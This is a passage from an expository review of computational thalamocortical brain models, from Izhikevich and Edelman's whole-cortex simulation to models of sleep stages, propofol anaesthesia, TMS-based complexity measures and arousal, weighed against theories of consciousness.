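In the Blue Brain and Allen circuits, the thalamus sends spikes to the cortex but receives none back, and the cortex consists of one or a few sensory areas. Years earlier, Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman had instead simulated all areas of the human cortex together with the thalamus, but with far fewer cells and synapses per square millimetre than real tissue has (*Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, 2008). They started with the thalamocortical system because they considered it necessary for human consciousness.

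Edelman had already worked on a smaller thalamocortical model. In *Neural dynamics in a model of the thalamocortical system*, Lumer, Edelman and Tononi (1997) studied how fast synchronous rhythms emerge from cortical layers and their loops with the thalamus. In a companion paper, they changed spike timing to test what the synchrony does. A year later, Tononi and Edelman published the dynamic core hypothesis. The 2008 model added many cortical regions, the long-range connections between them, and learning at the synapses.

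### Human tracts, cat wiring and rat cells

The model's overall shape comes from diffusion tensor imaging (DTI), a kind of MRI that detects the direction water moves along bundles of axons. Izhikevich and Edelman used two human scans, including one of Izhikevich's brain. They placed cell bodies on the folded cortical surface and connected distant areas along white-matter tracts. Signals took longer to travel along longer fibres, up to 20 ms. The model lacks small bundles of axons because DTI doesn't detect them.

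A million neurons would be spread very thinly over a human cortex. Izhikevich and Edelman therefore shrank all distances by a factor of four, giving a cortex 40 mm across and a neuron density closer to that in animals.

The local wiring follows a detailed reconstruction of cells in the visual cortex of cats, which gave the model eight excitatory and nine inhibitory cell types. These differ in shape, the layer they occupy and the layers they target. The thalamus brings the total to 22 with five more types: excitatory cells in specific and nonspecific nuclei, inhibitory interneurons in both, and the inhibitory cells of the reticular nucleus. Specific and nonspecific cells roughly correspond to core and matrix cells, and they both drive the cortex and respond to it. However, all the thalamic cells have axons resembling those of the LGN. The LGN is a core-type nucleus, so its axons are a doubtful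 guide to how nonspecific cells project.

The model cells' firing patterns come from recordings in rat brain slices. The model has almost half a billion synapses, an average of about 500 per cell, whereas a layer 5 pyramidal neuron in a rodent has about 10,000. Every cortical area has essentially the same internal circuit, so the model's frontal lobe has the local wiring of a cat's visual cortex.

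### Dendrites that spike by a simple rule

Each cell has a compartment for the soma and several for the dendrites, with at least one apical compartment in every layer the dendrite reaches. The program adds compartments until none has more than 40 synapses, which makes tens of millions in all. Every compartment follows Izhikevich's two-variable equation, here in physical units:

$$C\frac{dv}{dt} = k(v - v_r)(v - v_t) - u + I, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = a\left[b(v - v_r) - u\right]$$

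Here $C$ is the capacitance, $v_r$ the resting voltage and $v_t$ the threshold when $u$ and $I$ are zero. The constant $k$ scales both the return to rest below the threshold and the accelerating rise above it. The current $I$ comes from synapses and neighbouring compartments. At the peak of the spike, usually about 50 mV, $v$ and $u$ reset as in the simpler version.

A dendrite in this model can therefore spike on its own. One active synapse usually raises the local voltage by less than 10 mV and the voltage at the soma by less than 1 mV. But three or four full-strength synapses active together in the same compartment can trigger a dendritic spike that makes the soma fire once or in a burst. The same synapses have less effect when spread across different compartments. Spikes at the soma can also travel back and trigger spikes in the dendrites.

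These are most of the ingredients of BAC firing, but Izhikevich and Edelman do not report testing it as Hay and colleagues did. The model also produces the dendritic spike with a reset rule instead of calcium channels, so it has no such channels for an anaesthetic or a neuromodulator to act on.

Synapses change over two time scales. Over hundreds of milliseconds, a factor $x$ scales the strength of each synapse:

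$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1 - x}{\tau_x}, \qquad x \leftarrow p\,x \text{ after each incoming spike}$$

Repeated use weakens the synapse if $p$ is below 1 and strengthens it if $p$ is above 1. In either case, $x$ returns to 1 over the time $\tau_x$.

Lasting changes in synaptic strength follow spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a synapse grows stronger if its input arrives just before the receiving cell fires and weaker if it arrives just after. Izhikevich and Edelman used spikes in the dendritic compartment where the synapse sits, whereas most models count only spikes at the soma. A synapse can therefore strengthen or weaken even while the soma is silent. Simulated dopamine controls the speed of learning, and STDP doesn't apply to inhibitory synapses.

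### Half an hour of noise

The program ran on a cluster of 60 processors and took a minute to simulate one second. With no spikes at the start, the network stayed silent. Izhikevich and Edelman tried to start it with a few random spikes, but activity died out within about a second. This happened regardless of how many spikes they added, how strong the synapses were or how large the network was, up to 10 million neurons.

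Real synapses sometimes release a little transmitter without a spike. Izhikevich and Edelman added this to the model at an average rate of one random release per synapse per second, and left plasticity on. If they stopped the random release early, activity faded, but it took longer to fade the longer the release had been running. After 30 simulated minutes of random release, the network kept firing without it.

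Izhikevich and Edelman's explanation is that STDP had strengthened connections that support "polychronous" activity, in which neurons fire in a fixed order with fixed delays. Such patterns can keep travelling around the network. Networks of 10,000 neurons or fewer could not sustain their activity this way. The researchers ran the model for another 30 simulated minutes without noise and used the final state as the starting point for most of their experiments. At a minute of computing per simulated second, the whole preparation took about 60 hours.

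### One extra spike

With the noise off, the model always produces the same activity from the same starting state. Izhikevich and Edelman ran it twice from one state, but in the second run they added one spike to a single pyramidal neuron in the frontal cortex. For a few hundred milliseconds, the total electrical activity looked much the same in both runs. Then the runs diverged, and the difference eventually reached every neuron.

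When Izhikevich and Edelman added a spike, the network's activity took 400 ms on average to differ from the original by one standard deviation. Removing a spike had the same effect, and the type and location of the neuron made no significant difference. Larger networks diverged faster. When they added a single synaptic input instead of a spike, the disturbance spread more slowly and often disappeared.

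This sensitivity to tiny changes is a defining feature of chaos, and Izhikevich and Edelman interpret it in two ways without choosing between them. Individual spikes may be too volatile to mean anything, so that only the statistics of firing matter, or every spike of every neuron may help determine what the brain does at a given moment. In support of the second interpretation, they cite experiments in which people felt the stimulation of a single touch fibre, and in which stimulating a single cortical neuron changed how rats responded in a detection task. In *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, Ramezanian-Panahi, Abrevaya and colleagues (2022) call the model the first attempt to reconstruct the whole cortex, but they count its extreme sensitivity as a shortcoming and mention only the statistical interpretation.

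Living cortex amplifies single spikes too. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) recorded from the whisker area of rat cortex and found that one extra spike in a neuron leads to about 28 more in the cells it contacts. They calculated that this amplification makes each neuron's voltage fluctuate by 2.2–4.5 mV. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates, because these fluctuations carry no information.

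Experiments that activate one neuron for longer seem to favour the other reading. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* describes stimulating single pyramidal neurons with light in awake mice. Within 132 ms, about 15% of the other neurons in view fired more, and fewer than 1% fired less. Its 2026 version reports that the researchers could also decode where the disturbance had started. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, cite other studies in which activating one cortical neuron measurably affected brain state, movement or perception. But the light in the mouse experiment stayed on for 100 ms, long enough for several spikes, so one neuron can evidently have an effect even if not every one of its spikes does.

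Izhikevich and Edelman's experiment can't show which reading is right, because both predict the divergence it produced. To choose between them, we would need to know whether the differences carry information or affect behaviour, and this model has neither sensory input nor behaviour. The small number of synapses may also exaggerate the effect of each spike, but the effect is probably not an artefact, since a much more detailed model shows it too.

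In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019) ran Blue Brain's 2015 circuit with all its random events identical from run to run. Adding one spike completely changed the later activity, as did a current so weak that it moved most spikes by less than 0.05 ms.

*Intrinsic chaos control in cortical circuits* points out that unchecked chaos would make responses to sensory input unreliable. Nolte and colleagues therefore restored the randomness and fed the circuit thalamic spikes recorded during whisker movements. The runs still diverged, but some neurons fired at almost exactly the same moments in every trial. The thalamus provided only 7% of the connections onto layer 4 cells and even fewer in the deeper layers. When the researchers replaced the cortical cells' responses with recorded spontaneous activity, most of the extra reliability disappeared, so the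 cortical connections were helping to produce it. Izhikevich and Edelman's model might show the same behaviour, but they tested it only without input.

### Rhythms, waves and slow signals

Without external input, the network fired at plausible rates. Pyramidal cells averaged 2 or 3 spikes a second at irregular intervals. Basket cells, a fast-firing inhibitory type, averaged 7 or 8 in most layers and over 20 in layer 5. The basket cells produced local gamma rhythms of 40–50 Hz, but these were out of phase between locations and cancelled out over about a centimetre. This fits with gamma being weaker in recordings from the scalp than in those from inside the brain.

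Across the whole network, the strongest rhythms were delta (1–3 Hz) and alpha (about 10 Hz), though neither was built into any cell type. Izhikevich and Edelman acknowledge that simple networks of spiking neurons can also generate delta, alpha and gamma rhythms. They were more struck by the differences between regions, such as the strong beta rhythm (about 20 Hz) in the motor and somatosensory areas. Since every area has the same internal circuit, these differences must come largely from the white-matter connections, and a model of one small piece of cortex could not have produced them.

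Waves of activity also appeared and vanished in various places. They were up to a centimetre across and moved at about 0.1 metres per second, like waves in brain slices and in the visual cortex of anaesthetised rats. Waves in the motor cortex of monkeys are faster.

Izhikevich and Edelman also calculated the fMRI signal that the simulated activity would produce, keeping only fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz. They compared the signal in each part of the cortex with the signal in the posterior cingulate, an area near the midline. In some areas the two rose and fell together, and in others they moved in opposite directions, much as in people at rest. Christopher Honey and colleagues had found similar patterns in 2007 with a model that simulated whole cortical areas without individual neurons, so the patterns are weak evidence that Izhikevich and Edelman modeled the neurons accurately.

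### What self-sustained activity is evidence for

Edelman thought the model's spontaneous activity was important for consciousness. In the interview *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?* (Kruglinski, 2009), he listed its continual firing, brain waves and resting state, and called such properties "necessary to the idea of a conscious artifact", but he didn't claim they were sufficient.

Even if self-sustained firing is a necessary condition, it is an easy one to meet. Networks of a few thousand integrate-and-fire neurons can sustain irregular activity without dendrites or a thalamus. To show that either one matters in their model, Izhikevich and Edelman would have had to remove it and see whether the activity changed, and they report no such test. The activity therefore gives no particular support to the dendritic theories or to Whyte and colleagues' account of the thalamus.

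Ongoing cortical activity does not distinguish consciousness from unconsciousness either, because the cortex stays active in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics. Izhikevich and Edelman note that delta rhythms are typical of sleep and alpha rhythms of an idling cortex, and the model's waves resemble those of anaesthetised animals. The model includes a simulated acetylcholine system, but in 2008 they left sleep for later work.

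The chaotic response to one spike is more relevant to the dynamic core hypothesis, because it shows that a disturbance in one place can reach the whole network, as an integrated system must allow. But chaos does not measure integration, because two unconnected chaotic networks would each be just as sensitive without carrying information about each other. Neural complexity, a measure Edelman helped develop, would be a more direct test, but the article gives no value for it.

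Lack of sensory input doesn't by itself rule out consciousness, since people dream with their eyes closed. But dreams draw on earlier experience, and this network had learned only from random noise. It had never received a stimulus such as a face or a touch, so the experiments can't show whether it would process one in the way these theories require. The strongest reason to consider the model relevant is that it combines, in simplified form, spiking dendrites, closed thalamic loops and connections across the whole cortex.

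### The tests that followed

In 2008, Izhikevich and Edelman said the model still needed calibration and validation, and planned to compare its responses to input with recordings from mammals. In a 2009 lecture abstract, *Large scale model of the human brain*, Izhikevich repeated the earlier findings and announced simulations of lesions, strokes, tumours and sleep, but gave no results from them. No full account of these simulations seems to have been published. The published evidence for the model therefore consists almost entirely of resemblances between its spontaneous activity and that of real brains.

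Some later models were tested more strictly. *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex* simulates the area that supplied Izhikevich and Edelman's local wiring, and checks both spontaneous activity and responses to images against recordings. The model's cortical cells receive no outside noise directly, so the variation from trial to trial comes mainly from interactions within the cortex. An earlier model of visual cortex reproduced the cells' spiking but not how the variability of their voltage depends on the stimulus, a fault that spontaneous activity alone would not have revealed. The cause was too much random input going straight into the cells.

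Pronold, van Meegen and colleagues built a newer model of the human cortex using better data. It represents each area of one hemisphere as a layered column with a surface area of one square millimetre. The model combines diffusion imaging with electron microscopy, electrical recordings and reconstructed cells, and relies less on cat data because more human data is now available. But it covers only the cortex, without the thalamic loops that Izhikevich and Edelman included.

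## Simulating waking, sleep and anaesthesia

Izhikevich and Edelman left sleep for later work. Three years before their article, Sean Hill and Giulio Tononi's *Modeling sleep and wakefulness in the thalamocortical system* (2005) had described a smaller model that could switch between waking and sleep modes. In most later models of sleep and anaesthesia, the modeller similarly changes a few conductances or connection strengths to imitate a fall in neuromodulators or the effect of a drug, then looks at which rhythm appears.

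In recordings from a waking brain, cortical neurons fire irregularly and mostly out of sync. Non-REM sleep has three stages, N1 to N3. The typical rhythm of N2 is the spindle, a burst of activity at 10–17 Hz in humans that lasts half a second to two seconds. In N3, the deepest stage, most cortical cells alternate between an up state, in which they fire, and a silent down state. Each cycle of this slow oscillation takes a second or more. In REM sleep, the EEG resembles that of waking.

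Neuromodulator levels change along with the EEG rhythms. According to *The EEG as an index of neuromodulator balance in memory and mental illness*, forebrain acetylcholine is lowest in deep sleep, when noradrenaline and serotonin are below their waking levels but still available. In REM sleep, acetylcholine rises again while the other two fall to their minimum. The cortex can therefore produce a waking-like EEG with two quite different mixtures of neuromodulators, one in waking and one in REM sleep.

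### How the slow oscillation works

Hill and Tononi simulated parts of two visual areas of a cat and the associated thalamic and reticular nuclei. According to a talk abstract, the Fields Institute's *Wakefulness and Sleep*, the model has about 65,000 neurons and 6 million connections. Each visual area has three layers instead of six. The cells are integrate-and-fire neurons with some extra currents, so the model can't be used to study dendrites.

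In the waking mode, the cells fire irregularly by themselves and respond selectively to visual stimuli. To produce sleep, it was enough to increase the potassium leak, a current through channels that stay open at any voltage. In living neurons acetylcholine closes many of these channels, so more of them are open when acetylcholine falls. A silent cell's voltage is roughly an average of the voltages towards which its leaks pull it, weighted by their conductances:

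$$V_{\text{rest}} = \frac{g_K E_K + g_L E_L}{g_K + g_L}$$

Here $g_K$ is the potassium leak, which pulls towards $E_K$, and $g_L$ stands for all other leaks, which pull towards $E_L$. Suppose that $E_K$ is −90 mV, $E_L$ is −60 mV and $g_L$ is three times $g_K$. The cell then rests at −67.5 mV. Raising $g_K$ by 80% lowers this to about −71 mV. The change is small, but it makes every cell harder to excite, and the network can no longer keep up steady irregular firing. It goes through this cycle instead:

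1. The network is silent. A persistent sodium current, which doesn't shut off within a millisecond as the ordinary one does, lifts some cells to their threshold.
2. Their spikes excite other cells, and the up state spreads. Synaptic input and the cells' own currents together sustain it.
3. Continued firing builds up two brakes. Potassium channels that respond to prolonged high voltage open, and synapses weaken with use.
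4. The brakes outweigh the excitation. As cells stop firing, their neighbours lose input and stop too, and the network falls into the down state.
5. During the silence the potassium channels close and the synapses recover, until the sodium current can start another up state.

*Computational Modeling of Information Propagation during the Sleep–Waking Cycle* gives equations for a similar brake, in which sodium that enters during firing opens potassium channels:

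$$\tau \frac{d[\text{Na}]}{dt} = \alpha Q - P([\text{Na}]), \qquad I_{\text{KNa}} = \bar g\,\frac{0.37}{1 + (38.7/[\text{Na}])^{3.5}}\,(V - E_K)$$

$[\text{Na}]$ is the sodium concentration inside the cells, $Q$ their average firing rate, $\alpha$ the inflow that firing causes and $P$ the rate at which pumps remove sodium. The constant $\tau$ sets how slowly the concentration changes, and $\bar g$ scales the current. Because of the exponent, a rise in $[\text{Na}]$ from 10 to 20 increases the conductance about tenfold. The current therefore hardly suppresses firing when an up state begins, but its effect grows quickly as sodium accumulates.

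In Hill and Tononi's model, connections within the cortex synchronise the slow oscillation. Slices of cortex produce this oscillation without any thalamus, and so does the isolated cortex modelled in *Sleep waves in a large-scale corticothalamic model constrained by activities intrinsic to neocortical networks and single thalamic neurons*. In that model too, a low potassium leak gives weak, non-rhythmic activity, much like a waking EEG. But an intact brain may be different. In *The thalamic low-threshold Ca2+ potential*, Crunelli, Errington and colleagues (2011) argue that the full slow oscillation needs oscillating cells in both the cortex and the thalamus, and that bursts from thalamic cells may help to start each up state.

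### Acetylcholine, histamine and GABA through the night

Krishnan, Chauvette and colleagues (2016), in *Cellular and neurochemical basis of sleep stages in the thalamocortical network*, increased the number of simulated states from two to four. Their network has only 500 pyramidal cells, 100 cortical inhibitory cells, 100 reticular cells and 100 thalamic relay cells, which excite the cortex. But its cells have a wider range of ion channels, and the cortical ones have a dendritic compartment as well as a soma.

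The simulations used the settings below to imitate the effects of acetylcholine, histamine and GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter. Values in every row except the last are multiples of the waking value.

| | Waking | N2 | N3 | REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium leak in cortical cells | 1 | 1.25 | 1.8 | 0.85 |
| Strength of excitatory synapses between pyramidal cells and from thalamus to cortex | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.8 |
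| Potassium leak in reticular cells | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Strength of inhibitory synapses | 1 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 0.75 |
| Voltage at which the h-current in relay cells is half open | −67 mV | −72 mV | −73 mV | −75 mV |

The first three rows mainly represent acetylcholine, the fourth GABA and the last histamine. The h-current (the I<sub>h</sub> of the Hay model) activates when a cell's voltage is low and raises it again. When histamine is plentiful, the current activates at a higher voltage, which helps keep relay cells out of the voltage range where they fire bursts.

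These settings produced four recognisable patterns without rhythmic input. In waking, pyramidal cells fired two or three spikes a second, and the network returned to its baseline after a brief pulse to the thalamus. In N2, spindles appeared every 3–10 seconds, and in N3 there was a slow oscillation of 0.5–1 Hz. REM looked like waking with short, local episodes of 7–15 Hz activity.

Krishnan and colleagues then searched for the smallest changes that would produce each sleep stage. Spindles required a fall in histamine in the thalamus, and they were weak and scattered unless acetylcholine fell there too. Going from N2 to N3 required a fall in acetylcholine in the cortex, which no combination of changes in the thalamus could replace. In the model, this fall increases the potassium leak and strengthens excitatory synapses, and the transition required both effects. The higher leak alone silenced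 the network, while the stronger synapses alone made it continuously active.

This doesn't fit easily with Hill and Tononi's result, in which a higher leak was sufficient. The two groups started from different states and used different cells, so both could be right about their own models, but at most one can be right about how much has to change in a living cortex.

The model also suggested an explanation for a difference between species. In recordings from cats and mice, spindles and slow waves tended to grow stronger together during sleep, but in a human patient with electrodes on the surface of the brain, one tended to be strong when the other was weak. The model matched the animals when acetylcholine in deep sleep fell to 75% of its waking level, and the patient when it fell to 45%. This explanation is more useful than another resemblance between EEGs because measuring acetylcholine could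 test it. However, the human data came from only one person, whom doctors were monitoring for epilepsy.

Other groups can now run a version of the model in the NEURON simulator. *Python/NEURON code for simulating biophysically realistic thalamocortical dynamics during sleep* describes this version and calls the original model one of the few biophysically realistic network models of different sleep stages.

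### Spindles in a detailed piece of thalamus

The Blue Brain Project modelled the thalamus separately from the cortex. Iavarone, Simko and colleagues (2023), with Hill as senior author, describe the thalamic model in *Thalamic control of sensory processing and spindles in a biophysical somatosensory thalamoreticular circuit model*. It has about 14,000 neurons and 6 million synapses, and covers part of a mouse thalamic nucleus that relays touch from the body and the neighbouring part of the reticular nucleus. As with the cortical circuit, the group worked out the wiring from the shapes of reconstructed cells. They did not tune the network to produce any rhythm.

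To simulate waking, the group sent random spikes along simulated fibres from the body and from the cortex. The thalamic cells fired fewer than ten times a second, mostly in single spikes, as in quietly awake animals. To simulate sleep, the group stopped the cortical spikes for half a second to imitate a down state, then restarted them for half a second to imitate an up state.

Spindle-like activity appeared in the up states. The returning cortical input made reticular cells fire bursts, which strongly inhibited the relay cells. Relay cells have calcium channels that become ready to open only while the cell's voltage is low. When the inhibition wore off, these channels opened and the relay cells fired bursts, which excited the reticular cells and started the next cycle.

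In the model, the thalamus alone produced spindles that grew and then shrank, as real ones do, although many researchers had attributed this pattern to the cortex. Each cycle recruited more reticular cells, partly through the gap junctions that connect them. Meanwhile, the synapses weakened with use, and the reticular cells increasingly inhibited one another. Without gap junctions, no spindle-like activity developed. When the synapses from reticular to relay cells recovered in 85% of the usual time, the oscillation never stopped. Because such a small change kept the oscillation going, a living thalamus probably has other ways to end a spindle as well.

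Because Iavarone and colleagues impose the up and down states from outside, their model can't explain the slow oscillation or how a brain falls asleep. It also can't test how spindles spread. Alain Destexhe's CNRS overview, *Network models of thalamocortical oscillations*, describes experiments in which thalamic oscillations lost their large-scale coherence when researchers removed or inactivated the cortex, but not when they cut the connections between cortical areas. In his models, loops between cortex and thalamus explain this, as long as cortical feedback mainly inhibits relay cells. Destexhe concludes that the thalamus generates these oscillations but the cortex triggers and controls them. The Blue Brain thalamus supports the claim that the thalamus generates them, but it has no cortex with which to test the cortex's role. It also lacks the matrix cells that the next stage of the argument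 about dendrites would require.

Iavarone and colleagues imitated neuromodulators by injecting current. Raising the voltage of the reticular cells and lowering that of the relay cells made the spindles fade, much as they do when N2 sleep deepens into N3. Krishnan's settings for low acetylcholine push the cells in the same directions. But Iavarone and colleagues say in their discussion that falling acetylcholine does the opposite, lowering the voltage of reticular cells and raising that of the thalamus. The injected current can represent either claim, because the model has no acetylcholine receptors to determine whether each cell's voltage rises or falls.

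### Propofol

Propofol is the most widely used anaesthetic, and it works largely by strengthening and prolonging inhibition through GABA<sub>A</sub> receptors. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation* notes that, at surgical doses, the human EEG shows slow waves across the whole scalp and an alpha rhythm (8–12 Hz) concentrated at the front.

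Ching and colleagues published a thalamocortical model of the alpha rhythm in 2010. The reviews *Biophysical Model* and *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* describe how, in this line of work, propofol drives the loops between thalamus and cortex into a persistent, synchronised alpha rhythm, which may prevent the cortex from responding to the outside world. In a related model of the rhythm's location, propofol weakens the h-current, which silences the thalamic cells behind the ordinary alpha rhythm at the back of the head, while stronger inhibition creates a new alpha rhythm in frontal loops.

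Soplata, McCarthy and colleagues (2017), in *Thalamocortical control of propofol phase-amplitude coupling*, tested whether the thalamus alone could produce the new rhythm. They simulated only 50 relay cells and 50 reticular cells. To model a low dose of propofol, they doubled the strength and duration of GABA<sub>A</sub> inhibition, and for a high dose they tripled both. The previously silent network then produced a steady alpha rhythm.

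In this model, the alpha rhythm under propofol is essentially a spindle that doesn't end. A normal spindle stops because calcium slightly strengthens the relay cells' h-current with every burst. This raises the lowest voltage the cells reach, until their calcium channels no longer become ready to open. Under propofol, stronger inhibition lowers the voltage enough after each burst for the bursts to continue. The h-current has to be fairly weak for the alpha rhythm to persist, but weakening it without the change in inhibition did not produce a steady rhythm.

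In Iavarone's simulation, spindles stop because synapses weaken and reticular cells inhibit one another. If that account is right, Soplata's explanation needs revising, because propofol would have to overcome these mechanisms rather than the one Soplata proposed.

Modellers also disagree about what propofol must do. When Krishnan and colleagues lengthened GABA<sub>A</sub> inhibition by 150% in their waking network, they got neither slow waves nor a synchronised alpha rhythm. Both appeared once they also lowered acetylcholine and histamine, and there is independent evidence that propofol lowers both chemicals. Soplata and colleagues had strengthened inhibition as well as lengthening it, and they could choose a favourable "background excitation", a constant current representing the combined effects of neuromodulators, the brainstem and the cortex. That current may therefore include part of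 what Krishnan and colleagues modelled explicitly.

Around the time people lose consciousness under propofol, their alpha rhythm is strongest in the troughs of the slow waves, but at deeper levels of anaesthesia it is strongest at the peaks. Soplata and colleagues imposed slow waves on a simulated thalamus and could produce either pattern by changing only the background excitation. They infer that propofol may determine which pattern a patient shows by lowering the voltage of thalamic cells.

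None of this establishes that alpha rhythms cause unconsciousness. *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness* lists other possible causes: slow waves restrict cortical firing to short up states and break the cortex into parts that work separately. Dendritic integration theory would add the uncoupling of apical dendrites, which a model of relay and reticular cells can't include.

### Sending in a pulse

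To find out whether an unresponsive patient is conscious, clinicians can disturb the cortex and record its response instead of observing its spontaneous rhythms. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil on the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse that makes the neurons below it fire. As *Eyes Open on Sleep and Wake* explains, the pulse reaches the cortex without passing through the senses, so the EEG shows how strongly one area can influence others.

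In waking, a single pulse of transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) sets off a series of waves in distant areas. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a review by an international expert group, reports that in N3 sleep the first wave is later and nearly twice as large, and a big slow wave follows at about 150 ms. Depending on the site stimulated, the response may stay close to where the pulse arrived.

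Casali and colleagues turned this difference into a number in 2013, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). They make a grid with a row for each part of the cortex and a column for each moment, and enter 1 wherever the pulse had a statistically significant effect and 0 elsewhere. A compression algorithm then counts how many distinct patterns the grid contains:

$$\text{PCI} = \frac{c\,\log_2 L}{L\,H}, \qquad H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

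$L$ is the number of entries in the grid, $c$ the number of patterns and $p$ the share of 1s. Dividing by $H$ corrects for grids with very few or very many 1s. If the pulse has only a local effect, or the same effect everywhere, the grid is repetitive and the score is low. The score is high when many areas respond differently from one another. PCI is therefore a practical measure related to the dynamic core's requirement that activity be both integrated and differentiated.

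Bensaid, Modolo and colleagues (2019), in *COALIA*, calculated PCI for a simulated brain. Their model has 66 cortical regions and one thalamus, connected according to human diffusion imaging. It simulates the average activity of groups of cells rather than individual neurons, with a small set of equations in each region for pyramidal cells and three classes of inhibitory cell. An ordinary computer can run the whole model in about real time. To switch the model from waking to sleep, they strengthened the connections between the thalamus and the cortex and weakened those within the cortex. They delivered 30 simulated pulses to the right motor cortex in each state.

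| | Model | Human recording |
|---|---|---|
| PCI in waking | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| PCI in sleep | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Duration of the waking response | 250 ms | 350 ms |

In the waking mode, the activity also reached several of the same areas as in the human recording, at similar times. In the sleep mode, it stayed in the motor cortex.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Bensaid and colleagues created the sleep state by weakening the links between cortical regions, and it's hardly surprising that the pulse then travelled less far. They also filled in the grid differently, marking the strongest 20% of values in each state instead of the statistically significant ones, which makes the close match in the scores harder to interpret.

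In 2009, Steven Esser, Hill and Tononi tried a more informative test, using a spiking model of three cortical areas. They compared three explanations for why signals stop spreading in deep sleep: the pulse tips the local cortex into a down state, open potassium channels make cells less responsive, or the balance of synaptic strengths shifts towards inhibition. Only the shift towards inhibition reproduced the response to a pulse. The potassium leak had been enough to produce slow waves in Hill and Tononi's earlier work but did not reproduce this response, which shows that testing with a pulse can reveal a wrong mechanism when simulating the spontaneous rhythm does not.

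Researchers calibrated PCI on people, whose complex responses come with billions of neurons, active dendrites and everything else in a brain. COALIA gets a waking score with just over a thousand equations and none of those things. A high PCI in a simulation is therefore poor evidence of consciousness for any theory that ties consciousness to a system's parts. Bensaid and colleagues don't suggest that COALIA has experiences, and say that they did not set out to study qualia.

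### Arousal without a brainstem

In a living brain, small groups of cells in the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the basal forebrain release the chemicals that keep the cortex awake. None of the models above contains these cells, so the modeller imitates their effects by changing conductances, currents or connection strengths by hand.

Izhikevich and Edelman's model includes simulated acetylcholine and dopamine, but their published experiments did not use either to induce a sleep-like state. In 2018, Srikanth Ramaswamy, Cristina Colangelo and Henry Markram added acetylcholine's measured effects on cells and synapses to Blue Brain's 2015 cortical circuit, making neurons more excitable and local synapses weaker as the concentration rose. Low concentrations produced slow, synchronous activity, and high ones produced faster, asynchronous activity. They had not tuned the circuit to do this, which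 counts in its favour, although they still chose the concentration themselves.

Stratton and Wiles (2015), in *Global segregation of cortical activity and metastable dynamics*, gave arousal a place in the circuit. In their model, a current from the brainstem enters the intralaminar nuclei, a part of the thalamus with diffuse matrix projections, which excite 1,000 cortical pyramidal cells. The cortex excites the reticular nucleus, and this inhibits the intralaminar nuclei. Each of these two thalamic structures is a single unit that adds up its inputs, so the whole loop comes down to

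$$T = I_{\text{AAS}} - R$$

$I_{\text{AAS}}$ is the input from the brainstem's ascending arousal system, $R$ is the total input from the cortex to the reticular nucleus, and $T$ is the output of the intralaminar nuclei, which goes equally to all pyramidal cells. When one group of cortical cells becomes more active, $R$ rises, $T$ falls and every other group receives less input. Distant parts of the cortex therefore compete even though few long-range axons are inhibitory. Stratton and Wiles argue that different levels of $I_{\text{AAS}}$ could move the cortex between sleep, waking and high vigilance. But $I_{\text{AAS}}$ is constant within each run, so here too the experimenter sets the network's level of arousal.

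No model in this group lets the cortex act on the brainstem, so nothing a simulated network processes can wake it up or send it to sleep. In animals and people, the cortex acts on the brainstem directly and through other structures, which is one reason a worrying thought can keep someone awake. The thalamus could still give the cortex some local control. In the sleep-like state of the model in *A multi-scale study of thalamic state-dependent responsiveness*, the thalamus barely responds to input, but strong and prolonged cortical input restores waking-like firing for as long as the input lasts.

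The chemistry is also much simpler than in real tissue. Krishnan and colleagues cite slice experiments in which activating muscarinic acetylcholine receptors weakened synapses both within the cortex and from the thalamus, whereas activating nicotinic ones weakened those within the cortex and strengthened those from the thalamus. Their model multiplies the strength of both kinds of synapse by the same factor, so it can't represent a state in which acetylcholine favours sensory input over the cortex's own activity, which many researchers consider an important part of being alert. The model also has no separate terms for noradrenaline or serotonin.

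Many of these receptors act slowly. So do the glutamate receptors that Suzuki and Larkum blocked in mice, and blocking them uncoupled the apical dendrites from the soma. The pyramidal cells in Krishnan's model have a dendritic compartment, but the conductance between it and the soma is the same in all four states.

Finally, these networks don't simulate the need for sleep, which grows during waking and shrinks during sleep, probably in part because substances such as adenosine build up and clear again. A network with conductances fixed at their waking values would be no closer to sleep after a simulated week than after a simulated second. Simpler mathematical models follow the sleep–wake cycle, but Krishnan and colleagues note that earlier ones did not derive all the main sleep stages from biophysical mechanisms.

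### Many routes to the same rhythm

A waking EEG is weak evidence that a simulated network is awake in the way a brain is, because many different changes to the models produce the same rhythms.

In *Self-sustained asynchronous irregular states and Up–Down states*, Destexhe varied only adaptation, the tendency of pyramidal cells to fire more slowly as they keep firing. His thalamocortical network fired irregularly, as in waking, when adaptation was weak, and alternated between up and down states when it was strong. Acetylcholine reduces adaptation in living cells, so this mechanism is plausible, but it differs from a change in potassium leak. Some of his networks fired irregularly with only a few tens of neurons.

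Bhattacharya, Patterson and colleagues (2014) took a less plausible route in *Engineering a thalamo-cortico-thalamic circuit on SpiNNaker*. They ran about 1,000 neurons on a computer designed for neural simulation and got an alpha rhythm typical of quiet waking. When they disconnected the reticular nucleus, the output resembled a sleeping EEG in some respects, but in a real brain this nucleus is active during sleep and helps to produce spindles. Although they acknowledge significant mismatches and present the work as a preliminary demonstration, the partial match shows how easily a biologically wrong change can produce sleep-like output.

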